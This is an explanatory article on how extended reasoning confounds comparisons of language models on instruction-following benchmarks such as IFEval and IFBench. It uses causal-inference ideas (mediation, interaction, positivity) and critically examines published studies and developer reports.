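# Extended reasoning as a confounder when language models are compared on instruction-following

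## What is being compared, and how instruction-following is scored

Instruction-following is how reliably a language model does what a prompt asks, including details such as length, format and forbidden words. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for deciding whether each answer complies. Some models write out extended reasoning before they answer, others answer immediately, and many can do either. Readers can't tell from a benchmark score alone whether the model reasoned first.

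Suppose a developer wants to show that a new training method improves instruction-following. The model trained with the method passes 82% of a benchmark's prompts and the comparison model passes 76%, but only the new model reasons before it answers. The six-point difference may come from the method, or it may come from the reasoning, in which case the older model would have gained as much by reasoning too. If reasoning alone adds eight points on this benchmark, the method may even have lowered the score by two. The training method is the property under study here, and reasoning is a possible confounder, which roughly means something that affects the score and happens to be present along with the method.

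Extended reasoning is text, called a trace, that a model generates to work through a request before it gives its final answer. The final answer is the part of the output meant for the user, and it is the part most benchmarks score. A reasoning model is one trained to produce a trace first. If asked for a poem without commas, such a model might fill a page with candidate rhymes separated by commas, then write an eight-line poem that contains none. It passes as long as the tester removes the trace before scoring.

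### Three ways to build the comparison

The simplest way to compare a model with and without reasoning is chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before it answers. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this with models ranging from about one billion parameters to large commercial systems, running each with the original prompt and again with the added request. The weights stay the same, but the added request gives the model another instruction to follow, and whoever scores the output has to decide where the reasoning ends and the answer begins.

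Many recent models instead have a built-in switch for extended reasoning. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model with the switch on and off. The inputs were identical except for a signal in the chat template, the formatting that software wraps around a user's text. This same-weights comparison is the cleanest of the three designs.

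Turning reasoning on or off changes more than whether the model produces a trace, because each mode is trained differently. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) describes how NVIDIA trained a small model for voice assistants and game characters. In the final training stage, its engineers used every sample in both modes, but put two non-reasoning samples in each batch for every reasoning one. They also capped generation at 4,096 tokens with reasoning and 1,024 without. A model's score with reasoning off therefore depends partly on how heavily its developer tuned that mode, which may differ between developers. Reasoning can also have several levels. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a reasoning-effort setting that increases both accuracy and output length as it is raised, so "reasoning on" is an incomplete description of that model.

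The remaining design compares two separately trained models. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary instruction-tuned models with reasoning models descended from the same base. Li and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-V3 with its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, and conceded that such comparisons are "not fully controlled", since a reasoning model may have had extra rounds of training. Any differences in data, training stages or reward signals after the common starting point change along with the reasoning. The developer with the six-point gain is using the loosest form of this design, in which the two models need not share a base.

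### IFEval, the standard example

Most of this literature uses the IFEval benchmark, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. To avoid relying on human graders or a second model as judge, they included only requirements that a short program can check. There are 25 types, including "use no commas", "answer with at least N words", "wrap the entire output in JSON" and "finish with this exact phrase". To make the 541 prompts, they added one to three of these requirements to a base request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and then edited the results by hand.

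Zhou and colleagues call each checkable requirement an "instruction". "Constraint" is clearer, since the whole prompt is also an instruction, but the metric names use their term. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which the model meets every constraint. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints in the benchmark that the model meets.

Each score comes in a strict and a loose version. Strict scoring runs the check on the response exactly as the model wrote it, so it can fail a response over formatting alone. For example, a model told to end with a given sentence may put that sentence in bold, and the asterisks then break the match. Loose scoring therefore applies three edits (strip the bold and italic markers, delete the first line, delete the last line) in every combination, including none. That gives eight versions, and a constraint counts as met if any of them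 satisfies it.

One of the benchmark's prompts asks whether Prada or Nike is the better brand for sneakers. The response must be entirely in capital letters, use the word "sneaker" at least ten times, and end with a postscript starting with "P.S." A model might open with the line "Sure, here is my answer:" and then argue for Nike in capitals, using "sneaker" twelve times and ending with a postscript.

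| Constraint | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Entire response in capitals | fail | pass, once the first line is gone |
| Postscript starting "P.S." | pass | pass |
| "Sneaker" ten or more times | pass | pass |
| Contribution to instruction-level accuracy | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Contribution to prompt-level accuracy | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

With nine sneakers instead of twelve, the prompt would fail under both versions, while the instruction-level count would drop to one of three (strict) or two of three (loose). Prompt-level scoring penalizes near misses heavily, especially when a prompt has many constraints. Zhou and colleagues warn that loose scoring can pass responses that break an instruction, for example when deleting a line brings an overlong response under its word limit. They treat it as a complement to the strict score.

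The choice of metric matters a good deal. In the original paper, the same GPT-4 responses score 76.9% at the prompt level under strict scoring and 85.4% at the instruction level under loose scoring. The 8.5-point difference is larger than the whole gain that the imaginary developer claimed. An "IFEval score" is also not always one of the four metrics, since *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports the average of all four.

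IFEval's programs check an answer's form but not its quality. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 17.55 for a degenerate baseline that satisfies some formatting constraints without meaningfully following the request. GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, scores 19.72. Reasoning that improves an essay raises the score only if it also helps the essay meet a checked constraint, such as a ban on commas.

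One IFEval prompt asks whether Pikachu is one of the Avengers and tells the model to think out loud before choosing from three fixed replies. A model that obeys will write reasoning into its final answer even when extended reasoning is turned off, so "without reasoning" does not always mean that the output contains no reasoning.

### ComplexBench and MathIF

A model can mostly satisfy each of IFEval's constraints without regard to the others. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, built ComplexBench for instructions whose parts depend on one another. A prompt may set tasks to do in sequence (a chain) or make requirements conditional (a selection), such as describing a painting in English if it contains an animal and otherwise in Chinese. These structures can also be nested. The benchmark has 1,150 instructions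 and 5,306 yes-or-no scoring questions. Where a rule can settle a question, a language model extracts the relevant passage and a program checks it; the language model judges the rest itself. A "no" on one question also fails the questions that depend on it. The Mona Lisa contains no animal, for example, so a model that describes it in English loses every question about the Chinese branch. The final score is the share of questions answered "yes". On a sample of 200 instructions, this procedure agreed with human graders on 95% of the rule-checked questions and 86% of the open-ended ones, so it is noisier than IFEval, but it can assess content.

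MathIF, from Fu and colleagues, attaches constraints to mathematics, on the theory that reasoning models deserve a test in the domain for which their developers mostly trained them. It has 420 problems, from primary-school word problems to olympiad questions, with 15 constraints in four categories: length, wording, format, and how the response begins or ends. A third of the problems carry one constraint, a third carry two and a third carry three. Programs do all the checking. For a prompt with $n$ constraints, where $I_i$ is 1 if the model meets constraint $i$ and 0 if it does not,

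$$\text{hard accuracy} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} I_i, \qquad \text{soft accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i .$$

MathIF's hard accuracy is the same as IFEval's prompt-level accuracy. Its soft accuracy is close to instruction-level accuracy, but the benchmark score averages it over prompts instead of pooling all the constraints. If a model misses the only constraint in one prompt and meets all three in another, pooling gives 75% (3 out of 4), while averaging over the prompts gives 50%. MathIF also records separately whether the model solved the problem, so correct solutions that break a constraint can be identified.

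### What developers report in 2026

Recent model reports use alternatives to IFEval, especially IFBench. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench after finding that most models overfit to a small set of familiar constraints. Like IFEval, IFBench checks responses with programs, but it uses 58 new constraint types. All four Nemotron reports that NVIDIA published between April and November 2026 include IFBench. Three also include MultiChallenge, which uses a judge model to test whether a model keeps following instructions over several turns of conversation.

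Some of these reports give the reasoning setting beside the score, and others don't. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* does this well. It lists whether reasoning was on or off for each of 21 benchmarks, along with the metric, the judge and the number of repeats, and includes a second table of results with reasoning off throughout. On IFBench, Bolt beats Qwen3.5-4B by 4.9 points when both models use reasoning and by 19 when neither does. Bolt loses by 5.6 points if only Qwen uses reasoning, and wins by 29.5 if only Bolt does. A developer who left out the settings could report any of these four gaps as the difference between the models.

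NVIDIA's larger models have three reasoning modes (off, regular and medium effort), and NVIDIA gives less detail about which one it used for scoring. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), neither the main results table nor the description of IFBench gives the mode behind the score of 70.9, though NVIDIA points readers to a public folder of evaluation recipes. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also list IFBench and MultiChallenge scores with no mode beside them. Readers will probably assume that reasoning was on, but that is a guess.

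DeepSeek states the reasoning setting in its column headings. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses "Non-Think", "High" and "Max", and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives an effort level under the model names. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which covers a model built for one company's internal requests, reports IFEval and MultiChallenge scores and labels its comparison models as thinking or no-think. These few reports, most of them from two companies, can't establish what developers in general do, but they do show that a table needs only one column to state the setting.

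Research papers that run these benchmarks can be more exact. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) turns reasoning on for every benchmark, removes the trace with a fixed parser before scoring, caps responses at 16,000 tokens on IFEval and IFBench, and uses prompt-level strict accuracy for both. *ComplexIF* (2026) runs IFBench's 300 test prompts with reasoning off and reports all four accuracies. It also calculates that sampling error gives a score near 45% a 95% confidence interval of about 5.6 points either way, so a six-point difference between two models on a test of that size may be partly or wholly noise.

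The metric can differ even between reports from the same company. NVIDIA's June report gives a late checkpoint of Nemotron 3 Ultra a score of 81.7 on IFBench, measured as prompt-level loose accuracy. Its October report gives Nemotron 3 Ultra 82.9, measured as the share of constraints met per prompt under strict checking. Because the metrics differ, the similar scores don't show that the result was replicated.

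## When reasoning is a confounder and when it is part of the effect

The imaginary developer has two scores, one from a new model that reasons and one from an older model that doesn't. Judging the claim takes two more. Write $Y(p, r)$ for the benchmark score of a model with the property under study ($p = 1$) or without it ($p = 0$), run with extended reasoning ($r = 1$) or without it ($r = 0$). That makes four possible scores:

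| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Without the property | $Y(0,0)$ | $Y(0,1)$ |
| With the property | $Y(1,0)$ | $Y(1,1)$ |

The notation comes from causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with what would happen under different actions. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook, call such quantities potential or counterfactual outcomes, because some of them describe situations that never occurred. The developer observed only $Y(1,1)$ and $Y(0,0)$. The gap between them splits into an effect of the property and an effect of reasoning:

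$$Y(1,1) - Y(0,0) = \underbrace{[Y(1,1) - Y(0,1)]}_{\text{property, reasoning on}} + \underbrace{[Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)]}_{\text{reasoning, older model}}$$

It splits just as well through the other missing score:

$$Y(1,1) - Y(0,0) = \underbrace{[Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)]}_{\text{property, reasoning off}} + \underbrace{[Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)]}_{\text{reasoning, new model}}$$

Suppose the observed scores are 80 and 74. Here are two ways to fill in the rest.

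| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| $Y(0,1)$, older model with reasoning | 78 | 71 |
| $Y(1,0)$, new model without reasoning | 75 | 83 |
| Property, reasoning on | 80 − 78 = 2 | 80 − 71 = 9 |
| Property, reasoning off | 75 − 74 = 1 | 83 − 74 = 9 |
| Reasoning, older model | 78 − 74 = 4 | 71 − 74 = −3 |
| Reasoning, new model | 80 − 75 = 5 | 80 − 83 = −3 |

In case A, most of the six points come from reasoning, and the property accounts for only one or two. In case B, reasoning lowers both models' scores, so the property accounts for nine points and the published gap understates its effect. The scores of 80 and 74 fit both cases equally well. A reader who suspects that reasoning inflated the gap may be right, but needs at least one of the missing scores to show it.

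The property has two values in case A because reasoning helps the new model slightly more than the older one (five points against four). The one-point difference is an interaction:

$$I = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)$$

The interaction is 80 − 75 − 78 + 74 = 1 in case A and zero in case B. The arithmetic is correct whether we split the gap through $Y(0,1)$, which attributes the interaction to the property, or through $Y(1,0)$, which attributes it to reasoning.

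NVIDIA's results for its Bolt model allow the same calculation with real instruction-following scores. Bolt leads Qwen3.5-4B by 29.5 points when only Bolt reasons, by 4.9 when both reason, and by 19 when neither does. The 29.5 points can be split into the 4.9-point lead plus the 24.6 points that reasoning must add to Qwen's score, or into the 19-point lead plus the 10.5 points that reasoning adds to Bolt's. The interaction is −14.1 points, and Bolt's lead is about four times as large with reasoning off for both models as with it on.

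### Reasoning that merely accompanies the property

Whether it is a mistake to use the plain gap depends on why the new model reasons. Suppose a company changes how it filters its training data and, in the same release, turns reasoning on by default. The filtering didn't cause the reasoning, since the company could have done either without the other. If the company advertises the six-point gap as the benefit of filtering, reasoning is a confounder, because the gap also includes any effect of reasoning.

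The remedy is to compare the two models at the same reasoning setting. Either setting will do, and in case A the two give similar results. When the results differ as much as they do for Bolt, it makes sense to choose the setting people will use the model in, but reporting both is better.

### Reasoning that the property causes

Suppose the property is a training method that rewards correct final answers, and the model learns to write long traces because they get more reward. Reasoning is then a mediator, meaning a step through which the method produces part of its effect. The total effect of adopting the method on the score is $Y(1,1) - Y(0,0)$. If the models don't differ in other ways, the plain gap measures this effect, and the missing scores aren't needed.

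A direct effect is the part of the total effect that doesn't pass through the mediator. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin, which may also affect the disease. A researcher who wants to know how much the drug benefits people under their existing aspirin habits needs the total effect. A researcher deciding whether doctors should encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment needs the drug's direct effect, both with aspirin and without it. Similarly, someone choosing between two models at their default settings needs the total effect, while someone who plans to switch reasoning off to save time and money needs the direct effect.

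Pearl defines two kinds of direct effect. A controlled direct effect fixes the mediator at a chosen level for every model, so there is one for each reasoning setting: $Y(1,1) - Y(0,1)$ and $Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)$. The natural direct effect keeps the mediator at the level it would have had without the treatment. If older models don't reason, that level is $r = 0$, and the natural direct effect is $Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)$.

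Natural and controlled direct effects can differ a lot. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because it is measured with the patient taking no aspirin, as they would if untreated. The controlled direct effect with aspirin is not zero. The equivalent for language models would be scores of 74 in every cell except $Y(1,1)$, which is 80. The method and reasoning then raise the score only in combination. The natural direct effect is zero, and so is the natural indirect effect, which is what the older model would gain from reasoning alone, $Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)$. Yet the total effect is six points, all of it interaction. It would be correct to report that the method has no natural direct effect, but wrong to conclude from this that reasoning deserves all the credit.

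A four-way decomposition due to the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, which *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* sets out in nearly the same notation, makes this explicit. It has separate terms for the direct effect, for mediation alone, for interaction alone, and for mediation and interaction together. If the new model always reasons and the older one never does, the term for interaction alone drops out, which leaves

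$$Y(1,1) - Y(0,0) = [Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)] + [Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)] + I .$$

This gives 1 + 4 + 1 for case A, 9 − 3 + 0 for case B, and 0 + 0 + 6 for the aspirin-like case.

### Why adjusting for a mediator removes a real effect

Comparing models at the same reasoning setting controls for reasoning when it is a confounder, but when reasoning is a mediator, the comparison leaves out part of the method's effect. In case A, a reviewer who insists on equal settings will conclude that the method adds one or two points. If the method caused the model to reason, the other four or five points are also part of its effect. Hernán and Robins call this overadjustment. Holding the mediator fixed blocks the part of the effect that runs through it, which biases the estimate of the total effect. The result may still be a good estimate of a direct effect, if that is what the reviewer wanted to know.

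Overadjustment can make a method look weaker, but it can also exaggerate an effect or reverse it, as Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) show in *Not always towards the null*. They simulated the effect of education on breast cancer, with smoking as a mediator. In the simulation, education lowers the risk by reducing smoking but raises it by more through other pathways. The total effect is an increase of 2 percentage points. Adjusting for smoking raises the estimate to 13 percentage points.

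Adjusting for a mediator shrinks the estimate when the effect through the mediator has the same sign as the combined effect of all other paths, as in case A. When the signs are opposite, adjustment inflates the estimate, as in case B, where the total effect is six points and the adjusted one is nine. But if the mediated effect is the larger of the two opposing effects, the estimate changes sign. With $Y(0,1) = 82$ and $Y(1,0) = 72$, the total effect of the method is still +6, but at either reasoning setting the method lowers the score by two points. Smit and colleagues state these rules for cases without an interaction and for measures such as differences in percentage points. Odds ratios, which logistic regression produces, can change when a researcher adjusts for a variable even if it is neither a confounder nor a mediator.

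So the reviewer has to know whether the property caused the reasoning, which the scores alone can't show. Hernán and Robins point out that even when the order of events is known, data alone can't determine whether the treatment affected the later variable. The scores in case A would be the same if the company had added reasoning as a separate product decision. The reviewer needs evidence about how the developer built the model, such as whether traces grew longer during the training stage under study or were introduced by a different stage. Often both will be partly true. A method might lengthen the traces of a model that an earlier stage had already taught to reason, in which case no simple comparison of reasoning on and off measures the method's effect.

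### When the effect of reasoning depends on the property

Interaction can accompany either confounding or mediation. It means that the property's effect depends on whether reasoning is on, so no single number describes it. Hernán and Robins define interaction by comparing the effect of one treatment at each level of the other, and show that the definition is symmetrical. If the property has a larger effect with reasoning on, then reasoning has a larger effect with the property present, by exactly the same amount. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* cautions that when a variable is both a mediator and part of an interaction, examining the two roles separately gives inaccurate estimates.

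Interactions are also harder to measure than gaps because they combine the errors of all four scores. If each score had an independent margin of 5.6 points either way, as *ComplexIF* calculated for a 300-prompt test, the margin on the interaction would be twice that, about 11 points. Running all four conditions on the same prompts should reduce this margin, but a one-point interaction like the one in case A is still far too small to detect.

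In *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) measured a noticeable interaction between step-by-step prompting and instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into one that carries out requests. The task was writing code, not following instructions about length or format. They ran the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems scored by running each solution against test cases. Each version was given the problems once as written and once with a comment on top asking it to think step by step. The table gives the share of problems solved.

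| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | Direct | Chain-of-thought prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.8% | 23.2% | +13.4 |
| Instruction-tuned | 64.6% | 49.4% | −15.2 |

The prompt raised the base model's score and lowered the tuned model's, and both changes are statistically significant. Instruction tuning raises the score by 54.8 points without the prompt and by 26.2 points with it. A researcher who ran the base model only without the prompt and the tuned model only with it would have reported a gain of 39.6 points, which is not the effect of tuning under either condition.

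The reversal vanished in larger models. The prompt changed the tuned model's score by −0.6 points at 7 billion parameters and by +2.4 at 14 billion, and neither change was significant. The base models still gained 16.5 and 28.7 points, so the interaction remained. It was about 29 points at 1.5B, 17 at 7B and 26 at 14B. A ceiling effect may explain part of it, because the larger tuned models already solve 84% of the problems without the prompt and could not have gained 28 points.

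Other model families behaved differently. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B showed no significant effect in either version, and the base version of CodeLlama-7B lost 6.7 points. Ghoshal and colleagues conclude that the prompt's effect depends on architecture, training and scale. That seems right, but it gives little basis for predicting the effect on another model.

They also write that instruction tuning is the only variable separating the two Qwen models. That is a little too strong, because the tuned models received the problems in a chat template and the base models received raw text. All answers were also limited to 512 tokens. With the prompt, 9.1% of the tuned 1.5B model's answers hit the limit before the code was complete, up from 1.2% without it, and every one of those failed. Truncation doesn't explain the whole drop, though, because even if every truncated answer had passed, the prompted score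 would rise only to 58.5%, about six points below the direct score.

The base model's 13.4-point gain is harder to interpret. *Position* (2025), a critique of reasoning tests on base models, describes an "instruction-following confound": a base model may fail a question because its output was not an attempt to answer it. A score of 9.8% might therefore reflect off-task text rather than poor programming. Ghoshal and colleagues found that the prompt shortened the base model's output from an average of 317 tokens to 253, and they suggest that the model treats the comment as ordinary documentation that comes before code. If so, the prompt helped by keeping the model on task rather than by making it reason. The study establishes that instruction tuning interacts with a prompt, but it is much less clear whether instruction tuning interacts with reasoning.

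### When the missing scores leave nothing to adjust

Ghoshal and colleagues could calculate all of this because they ran every combination. In many comparisons every model with the property reasons and no model without it does. A natural thought is to collect more models and let a regression separate the two effects. Take the simplest one:

$$\text{score} = a + b\,p + c\,r$$

Here $b$ is the effect of the property and $c$ the effect of reasoning. If $p$ and $r$ are equal for every model, the equation becomes $a + (b + c)\,p$. Average scores of 80 and 74 then give only $a = 74$ and $b + c = 6$. An effect of 1 for the property and 5 for reasoning fits these averages exactly, and so do effects of 9 and −3. Adding a hundred more models of the same two kinds would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not separate the two effects.

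Causal inference requires that every group the analysis adjusts for include some members who received each treatment, a condition Hernán and Robins call positivity. In their example, doctors give a new heart to every patient in critical condition, so the data contain no information about how such patients would have fared without a transplant. Other kinds of adjustment have the same problem. Matching models by size or release date doesn't help, because there is still no reasoning model that lacks the property. Weighting methods divide by the probability of each combination of reasoning and the property, which is zero for two of the four.

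Software may return estimates anyway. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, would split the six points about equally between $b$ and $c$ because that minimizes the penalty. The equal split would look like a finding about language models, but it would only reflect the penalty.

If the developer also runs the older model with reasoning and gets $Y(0,1)$, that score is enough to calculate the property's effect with reasoning on, but not its effect with reasoning off. The regression above would estimate the latter by assuming no interaction, so that $Y(1,0) = Y(1,1) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)$. For the 1.5B code models, that formula predicts a score of 36.0% for the tuned model without the prompt, but the actual score was 64.6%.

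A larger collection of models sometimes includes a few exceptions, such as two or three reasoning models without the property. An analyst can then compare only the kinds of model that appear on both sides. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* notes that an estimate from such a restricted comparison applies only to the cases that overlap. For example, if the exceptions are all small models, the result applies only to small models.

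A combination may be missing because nobody happened to run it or because it can't exist. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* calls these cases random and deterministic non-positivity. For language models the gap is often random, and an experiment can fill it: if a model has a reasoning switch, running the same weights with reasoning on and off supplies the missing score for that model. A benchmark can be rerun at will, but the same patients can rarely be tested both treated and untreated, which Pearl points out is what measuring a natural direct effect would require. The gap is deterministic when the property makes no sense without a trace. If a method's whole purpose is to make traces shorter, no model can use the method without writing a trace, so $Y(1,0)$ has no value to estimate.

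The older model may also have no reasoning switch. A tester could ask it to think step by step or train it further until it produces traces, and the two methods may give different values for $Y(0,1)$. Hernán and Robins describe a similar problem with the effect of gaining 20 kilograms, which might depend on whether a man gained them by eating more or by exercising less. Like "gains 20 kilograms", "with reasoning" can be too vague to define an outcome. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) gives some reason to expect a difference. On logic problems, ordinary models with a chain-of-thought prompt often reasoned more like people do in everyday life, while reasoning models followed formal rules even when the conclusions were intuitively unacceptable. A prompted score is still useful if the tester labels it as prompted.

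## How reasoning before the answer changes compliance

If the imaginary developer's older model has no reasoning switch, the easiest way to estimate $Y(0,1)$ is to ask the model to reason before it answers. Li and colleagues did this with 14 models on IFEval, and 13 scored lower with reasoning than without. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, fell from 75.2 to 59.0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, went from 90.6 to 90.2, a difference of about two of the benchmark's 541 prompts. These figures come from the preprint. The abstract in the conference proceedings covers more than 20 models and also reports lower scores with reasoning.

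If asking models to reason had no effect, each model's score would be as likely to rise as to fall, and 13 or more of the 14 scores would fall about once in 1,100 attempts. The true probability is somewhat higher because the models all answered the same prompts and several belong to the same families, but chance is still a poor explanation for the direction of the effect.

The size of the effect is much less settled. Losses as different as 16.2 points and 0.4 points give readers no standard correction to apply to other comparisons. If the developer's older model behaved like Llama-3-8B, the published six-point gap would badly understate the benefit of the new training method, as in case B of the previous section. If it behaved like Claude, reasoning would hardly matter. Both conclusions assume that a prompt asking for reasoning has no other effect on the model.

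### What else the prompt asks for

Li and colleagues tell the model to "first carefully think step by step about the constraints and conditions in the instruction". The model must put its thinking after the label "THINK:" and its official answer after "ANSWER:". The user's request appears below these directions, labelled "INSTRUCTION:".

The prompt directs the model to the constraints, which are what IFEval scores, so this part should help more than a bare "think step by step" would. The rest of the prompt adds work, because the model must also produce two labels in the right order, and some IFEval constraints conflict with them. One constraint requires the model to repeat the request before saying anything else, but the prompt has it start by thinking. Another requires the entire response to be in capital letters, and it's unclear whether the thinking counts as part of the response. A model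 can resolve these conflicts sensibly and still fail if the scoring rules treat them differently.

A third condition would separate the two effects. Keep the wrapper and the "ANSWER:" label but leave out the request to think, and call the resulting score $Y_{\text{label}}$. Then

$$Y_{\text{think}} - Y_{\text{plain}} = \underbrace{[Y_{\text{label}} - Y_{\text{plain}}]}_{\text{extra instructions}} + \underbrace{[Y_{\text{think}} - Y_{\text{label}}]}_{\text{reasoning}}$$

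Llama-3-8B's 16.2-point drop is the left-hand side of the equation. None of the prompts Li and colleagues print is labels-only, so either term on the right-hand side could account for most of the drop.

One of Li and colleagues' attempts to reverse the drop in compliance under chain-of-thought prompting was self-reflection, in which the model rereads its reasoning and answer and checks whether the answer meets every constraint. It then prints a reflection, a "Yes" or "No" verdict and a final answer, each under its own label. Compared with plain chain-of-thought prompting, this raised IFEval scores in 11 of 14 models but noticeably lowered them in two of the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers suspect that weak models are bad at criticizing their own work. That may be right, but the elaborate output format is also harder for a model with one billion parameters to follow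 than for Claude, and the same difficulty could account for part of the original drop.

### Four patterns, and the cases behind them

Li and colleagues read a large number of responses and sorted the differences into four patterns. Reasoning helps a model meet structural requirements and unusual demands on wording. It hurts when the model focuses on content and neglects a simple mechanical rule, or adds something helpful that the prompt forbids. They illustrate each pattern with a pair of responses from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one with reasoning and one without, but the responses don't always support the explanation.

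In the structure example, the prompt asks Claude to repeat the request and then give a name for a fashion company in double angle brackets. Without reasoning, Claude skipped the repetition. With reasoning, it met both constraints. The trace contains nothing about repeating the request, although Li and colleagues credit it with working as a checklist. Claude used the trace to brainstorm names and settled on "Cipher", but then proposed "Thread" in the answer.

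The wording example is more convincing. A cover letter had to end with exactly "Call me at 631-481-4867". Claude added a full stop when it didn't reason and left it out when it did. In the trace, Claude noted that the phone number must be the last text, with no "Sincerely" or signature after it. It mentioned only closing phrases, so Li and colleagues overstate the evidence when they write that the model realized it had to omit punctuation. Still, Claude restated the constraint just before writing the letter, and then met it.

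Li and colleagues' example of a forgotten mechanical rule is a hotel advertisement that must contain no commas and must start by repeating the request. The last sentence of the request contains a comma: "Before saying anything or giving your answer, please repeat the exact entire request above." With reasoning, Claude repeated the whole request and wrote the rest of the advertisement without commas, so it failed the comma check only because it copied the user's comma. Without reasoning, Claude left out the last sentence and passed both checks. The response with reasoning followed the repetition instruction more literally, and on that reading the two constraints can't both be met. When Li and colleagues later wrote a corrected answer to show models how to do better, they also left out the sentence.

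The evidence for the last pattern, harmful additions, is a haiku about a yacht. The poem must be in Italian, use the letter "n" at least four times and contain no commas. The poem Claude wrote with reasoning meets all three requirements, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so it contains no forbidden addition. They attribute the reported failure to commas in the reasoning trace. But the trace is in English, so a scorer that included it should also have failed the response on the Italian-only requirement, and the reported scores show a pass. Scoring the poem alone would have given a pass on all three requirements, so neither method explains the reported results.

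These four pairs come from a far larger set, which may contain better examples. Each pair compares only one response with one other, and a model that samples its words at random will sometimes pass and sometimes fail the same prompt with the same setting. The patterns are reasonable hypotheses about where reasoning helps and hurts, but they don't yet explain the average drop.

If the patterns are real, we should be able to predict from a prompt whether reasoning will help. Li and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. First, they asked each model to decide from the instruction alone whether to reason. The models chose reasoning in most of the cases where it helped, but also in many where it didn't. Even so, reasoning selectively beat always reasoning for 10 of 14 models on IFEval and for all of them on ComplexBench.

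Training a separate classifier for each model on half of the prompts worked better still. Accuracy on the other half was typically between 75% and 92%, but this is less impressive than it looks because the correct answer is "yes" only when reasoning produces a strictly better score, and every tie counts as a "no". Claude already passes about 90% of the prompts, so reasoning can rarely improve its score. A classifier that always answered "no" for Claude would be right about 90% of the time, and it would also restore the score Claude gets without reasoning. Part of the benefit of selective reasoning may therefore come from reasoning less often.

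### Constraint attention

Li and colleagues also looked inside some of the models for a mechanism. These models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, the model gives every earlier token an attention weight, which determines how much it draws on that token. The model has a stack of layers, each with several units called heads that work in parallel. Each head calculates its own set of weights, which add up to one.

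The measure, which they call constraint attention, takes four averages. Start with layer $l$ at the step $t$ where the model is about to write a token. Averaging the weights over the layer's $H$ heads gives one weight for each earlier token:

$$a^{(l,t)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} A_k^{(l,t)}$$

Next, mark the tokens of the prompt that state constraints, such as the words "do not use any commas", and call this set $C$. The average weight on those tokens is

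$$\alpha^{(l,t)} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(l,t)}$$

Averaging $\alpha^{(l,t)}$ over all the layers gives a curve that can be plotted as the response unfolds, first through the trace and then through the answer. To compare two responses, Li and colleagues instead keep the layers separate and average over the tokens of the answer, a set they call $\mathcal{A}$:

$$\bar\beta^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{A}} \alpha^{(l,t)}, \qquad \Delta\beta^{(l)} = \bar\beta^{(l)}_{\text{without reasoning}} - \bar\beta^{(l)}_{\text{with reasoning}}$$

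A positive $\Delta\beta$ means that the model gave the constraints less weight while writing its answer when it had reasoned first. Li and colleagues found positive values in most cases. In their plots for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, this drop in weight was larger on average when reasoning lowered the score than when it raised it, especially in the early and middle layers.

The first of these findings is largely arithmetic. Attention weights add up to one, so every token of the trace takes a share. If a prompt has 60 tokens and the model has written 100 tokens of its answer, evenly spread attention would give each earlier token 1/160, or 0.0063. With a 240-token trace between the prompt and the answer, each would get 1/400, or 0.0025. Constraint attention drops by 60%, even though the constraints' weight relative to the rest of the text is unchanged. The extra wording of the chain-of-thought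 prompt dilutes the weights a little further.

The difference between better and worse cases is more informative, because both kinds contain a trace, but it still doesn't establish that low attention caused the failures. The two groups consist of different prompts. If reasoning tends to fail on one type of constraint, such as a ban on commas, and models generally give that type little attention, low attention and failure will occur together even if neither causes the other. The violation could also cause the low attention, since a model that starts its answer in the wrong format may pay less attention to the format rule from then on. The measure also counts only attention to the constraint's original wording in the prompt. If a model copies "no commas" into its trace and then draws on the copy, it will score low on attention even if it follows the rule.

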